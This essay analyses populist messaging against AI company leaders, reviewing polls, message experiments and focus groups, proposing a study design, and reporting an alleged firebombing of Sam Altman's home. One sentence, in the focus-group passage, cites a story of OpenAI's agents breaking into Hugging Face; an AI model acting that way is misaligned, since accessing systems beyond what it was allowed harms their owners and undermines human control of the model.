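| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Make tech companies pay for the American jobs that AI eliminates | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| Fund help for those workers with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI | 47% | 48% | 50% |

Harris and Trump voters differ by 47 points on whether the elite has rigged the country, but hardly at all on the tax. An advocate who starts by denouncing a rigged system might therefore lose Trump voters who would have supported her proposal.

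*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticizes these questions for forcing people to choose between helping workers and enriching companies. The criticism is fair for the second row, since someone who thinks AI profits will eventually help workers could only answer "not sure." Wording also changed Blue Rose's results on AI in general. Asked about AI's "future development," 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. Asked about its long-term impact on society, 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic.

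Studies disagree about whether distrust of AI companies makes people want regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive of regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation across seven countries. Support was higher among people who thought AI was risky and people who knew more about it. If the 2026 findings are right, advocates would gain more by explaining the risks of AI than by attacking company leaders such as Altman.

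### What the message experiments tested

No published experiment appears to have tested the elite-power message on its own. The closest is probably a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran with 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each about children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

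In the message test, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. Inequality, the theme closest to the elite-power message, also did poorly, although people aged 25 to 34 responded well to it. That result may not apply to the elite-power message, because a person can accept that Altman is rich and still object to his deciding what AI may do. Clearer Thinking's survey of worries about AI treated inequality and concentrated power as separate concerns. The test only ranked messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind.

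*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and worse working conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

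Getting people to act was harder. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two reduced their willingness by about 3 points. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Advocates who rely on surveys could easily overestimate how many people will act.

In July and August 2026, Engagious, a company that tests political messages, held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions to scripts as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The second script replaced their warnings with the story of OpenAI's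 agents breaking into Hugging Face, and it persuaded people much better. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, so this is only suggestive. But it points to a problem for populists who quote the executives' warnings against them, because people who learn to distrust Altman may also stop believing him when he says AI is dangerous.

Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 political videos between January 2025 and March 2026, including some with populist messages about AI. It found that these increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The firm's presentation doesn't give the size of the effect, and a video can win votes for a party without changing anyone's view of AI laws.

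In another comparison, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that America needs data centers to compete with China. A demand that technology companies pay their fair share scored a net +44. A call to slow or stop construction, partly because data centers "make tech billionaires even richer," scored only +4. The gap seems to count against attacking billionaires, but the second reply might instead have done badly because many people don't want construction to stop.

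A better experiment would change one thing at a time. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a usable design. Researchers randomly assigned 7,867 adults to read either a short message about bias in AI or nothing. A new study could use five messages of equal length, about extinction, jobs, child safety, a company's unchecked power, and the same power in the hands of a named executive. Each would end by proposing the same law, and a sixth group would read nothing. The researchers would then compare support for the law, record who contacted a legislator, and ask whether replacing the executive would solve the problem and whether threats against him were excusable. About 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point difference reliably, which is fewer people in total than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

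### Reasons for advocates to use it

The message is easy to understand because most people have had a boss or a landlord who could make decisions about their lives without asking them. They don't need to understand machine intelligence to see why unchecked power is dangerous. One focus group participant from Illinois told Seismic's researchers that "the tech bros" saw only dollar signs and wanted to "make everything AI." Still, messages about jobs and children are just as easy to understand, and they did better than messages about inequality in the one test that compared them.

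The elite-power message also unites activists who agree on little else, as the letter and declaration that Bannon signed show. Ordinary voters agree mostly on remedies. A Trump voter who thinks America is basically fair may still want AI companies to pay for the jobs they eliminate.

People can also accept the elite-power message without believing that machines will rebel. That is convenient for advocates, and it also lets those who mainly fear an AI-enabled coup state that concern, which they would leave out if they talked only about AI escaping its makers.

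But she may not need the message to win agreement on policy. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, participants supported all six proposed policies, including federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch," whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. Making voters care enough to act is harder. Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue in the past year. Anger at a few famous men might raise its ranking further, but nobody has shown that it does.

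### Personal blame and false claims

Blaming individuals can make a structural problem look like a personnel problem. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson argues that this happened when OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, and the fight over who would lead the company overshadowed questions about AI risk and governance. Since then, Hassabis has given up daily control of Google DeepMind and Huang has left NVIDIA, but neither change gave the public any new power over those companies. If Altman resigned, his successor would face the same competitors and investors.

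Naming people can also help, because it makes clear who should respond to a demand. But advocates make a mistake if they only criticize Altman's character and don't propose a rule that would also bind his successor.

A message about corruption can also discourage the people it is meant to rouse. People who believe the companies have bought Congress may see little point in asking it for a law. One liberal woman in Engagious's focus groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of regulation, so destroying that trust could reduce support.

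Stories about villains also tempt campaigners to exaggerate. One script that Blue Rose tested claimed that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, then accused politicians of working "for the bots." As ITIF correctly points out, mainstream economic research doesn't support that number. Carlson's claim that Suchir Balaji was murdered did more damage because it cast suspicion on a particular man. Headlines about Tegmark's Novara interview also went beyond what he had reported. Such errors make it easy for the companies to dismiss even critics whose facts are correct.

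### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors allege that he traveled to the city to kill Altman, tried to break the building's glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

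Officers found kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning," according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). Prosecutors say the document called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and supposed addresses. They say Moreno-Gama also admitted in the document that he had tried to kill Altman.

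The motive in the documents is fear of extinction. Moreno-Gama wrote about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction," according to the federal complaint quoted by Fortune (2026). In their announcement, prosecutors didn't mention resentment of oligarchs or name any program, host or organization that inspired him. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, removed him from its chat server after the attack, The Decoder (2026) reported. His use of the server is not evidence that PauseAI encouraged violence.

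His lawyer, Diamond Ward, instead said he was having a mental health crisis, had no desire to harm anyone, and had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI's dangers, according to the Associated Press (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May, and a judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and who they thought might be a co-conspirator. The case had not yet gone to trial, but on July 8 a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

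Less is known about two shootings that month. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire hit Altman's home a few days after the firebombing. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center in his district. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers," but that police had not described a suspect or a motive.

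San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, responded to the firebombing by asking people to tone down their rhetoric about AI, according to KPRC (2026). Given the documented motive, her request applies more strongly to people who warn of extinction than to people who complain of oligarchy. A desperate listener who believes a few named men are about to kill everyone may conclude that killing them is self-defense. The elite-power message could make this worse by convincing that listener that no court or election can stop them. Almost everyone who hears either message remains peaceful, and one case can't show how much either message raises the risk of violence.

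Advocates can still name Altman when they criticize a decision he made. They do not need to publish his address, call him a murderer without evidence, or claim that lawful opposition is useless. The last claim is also false, because state attorneys general have forced him to change his plans for OpenAI.
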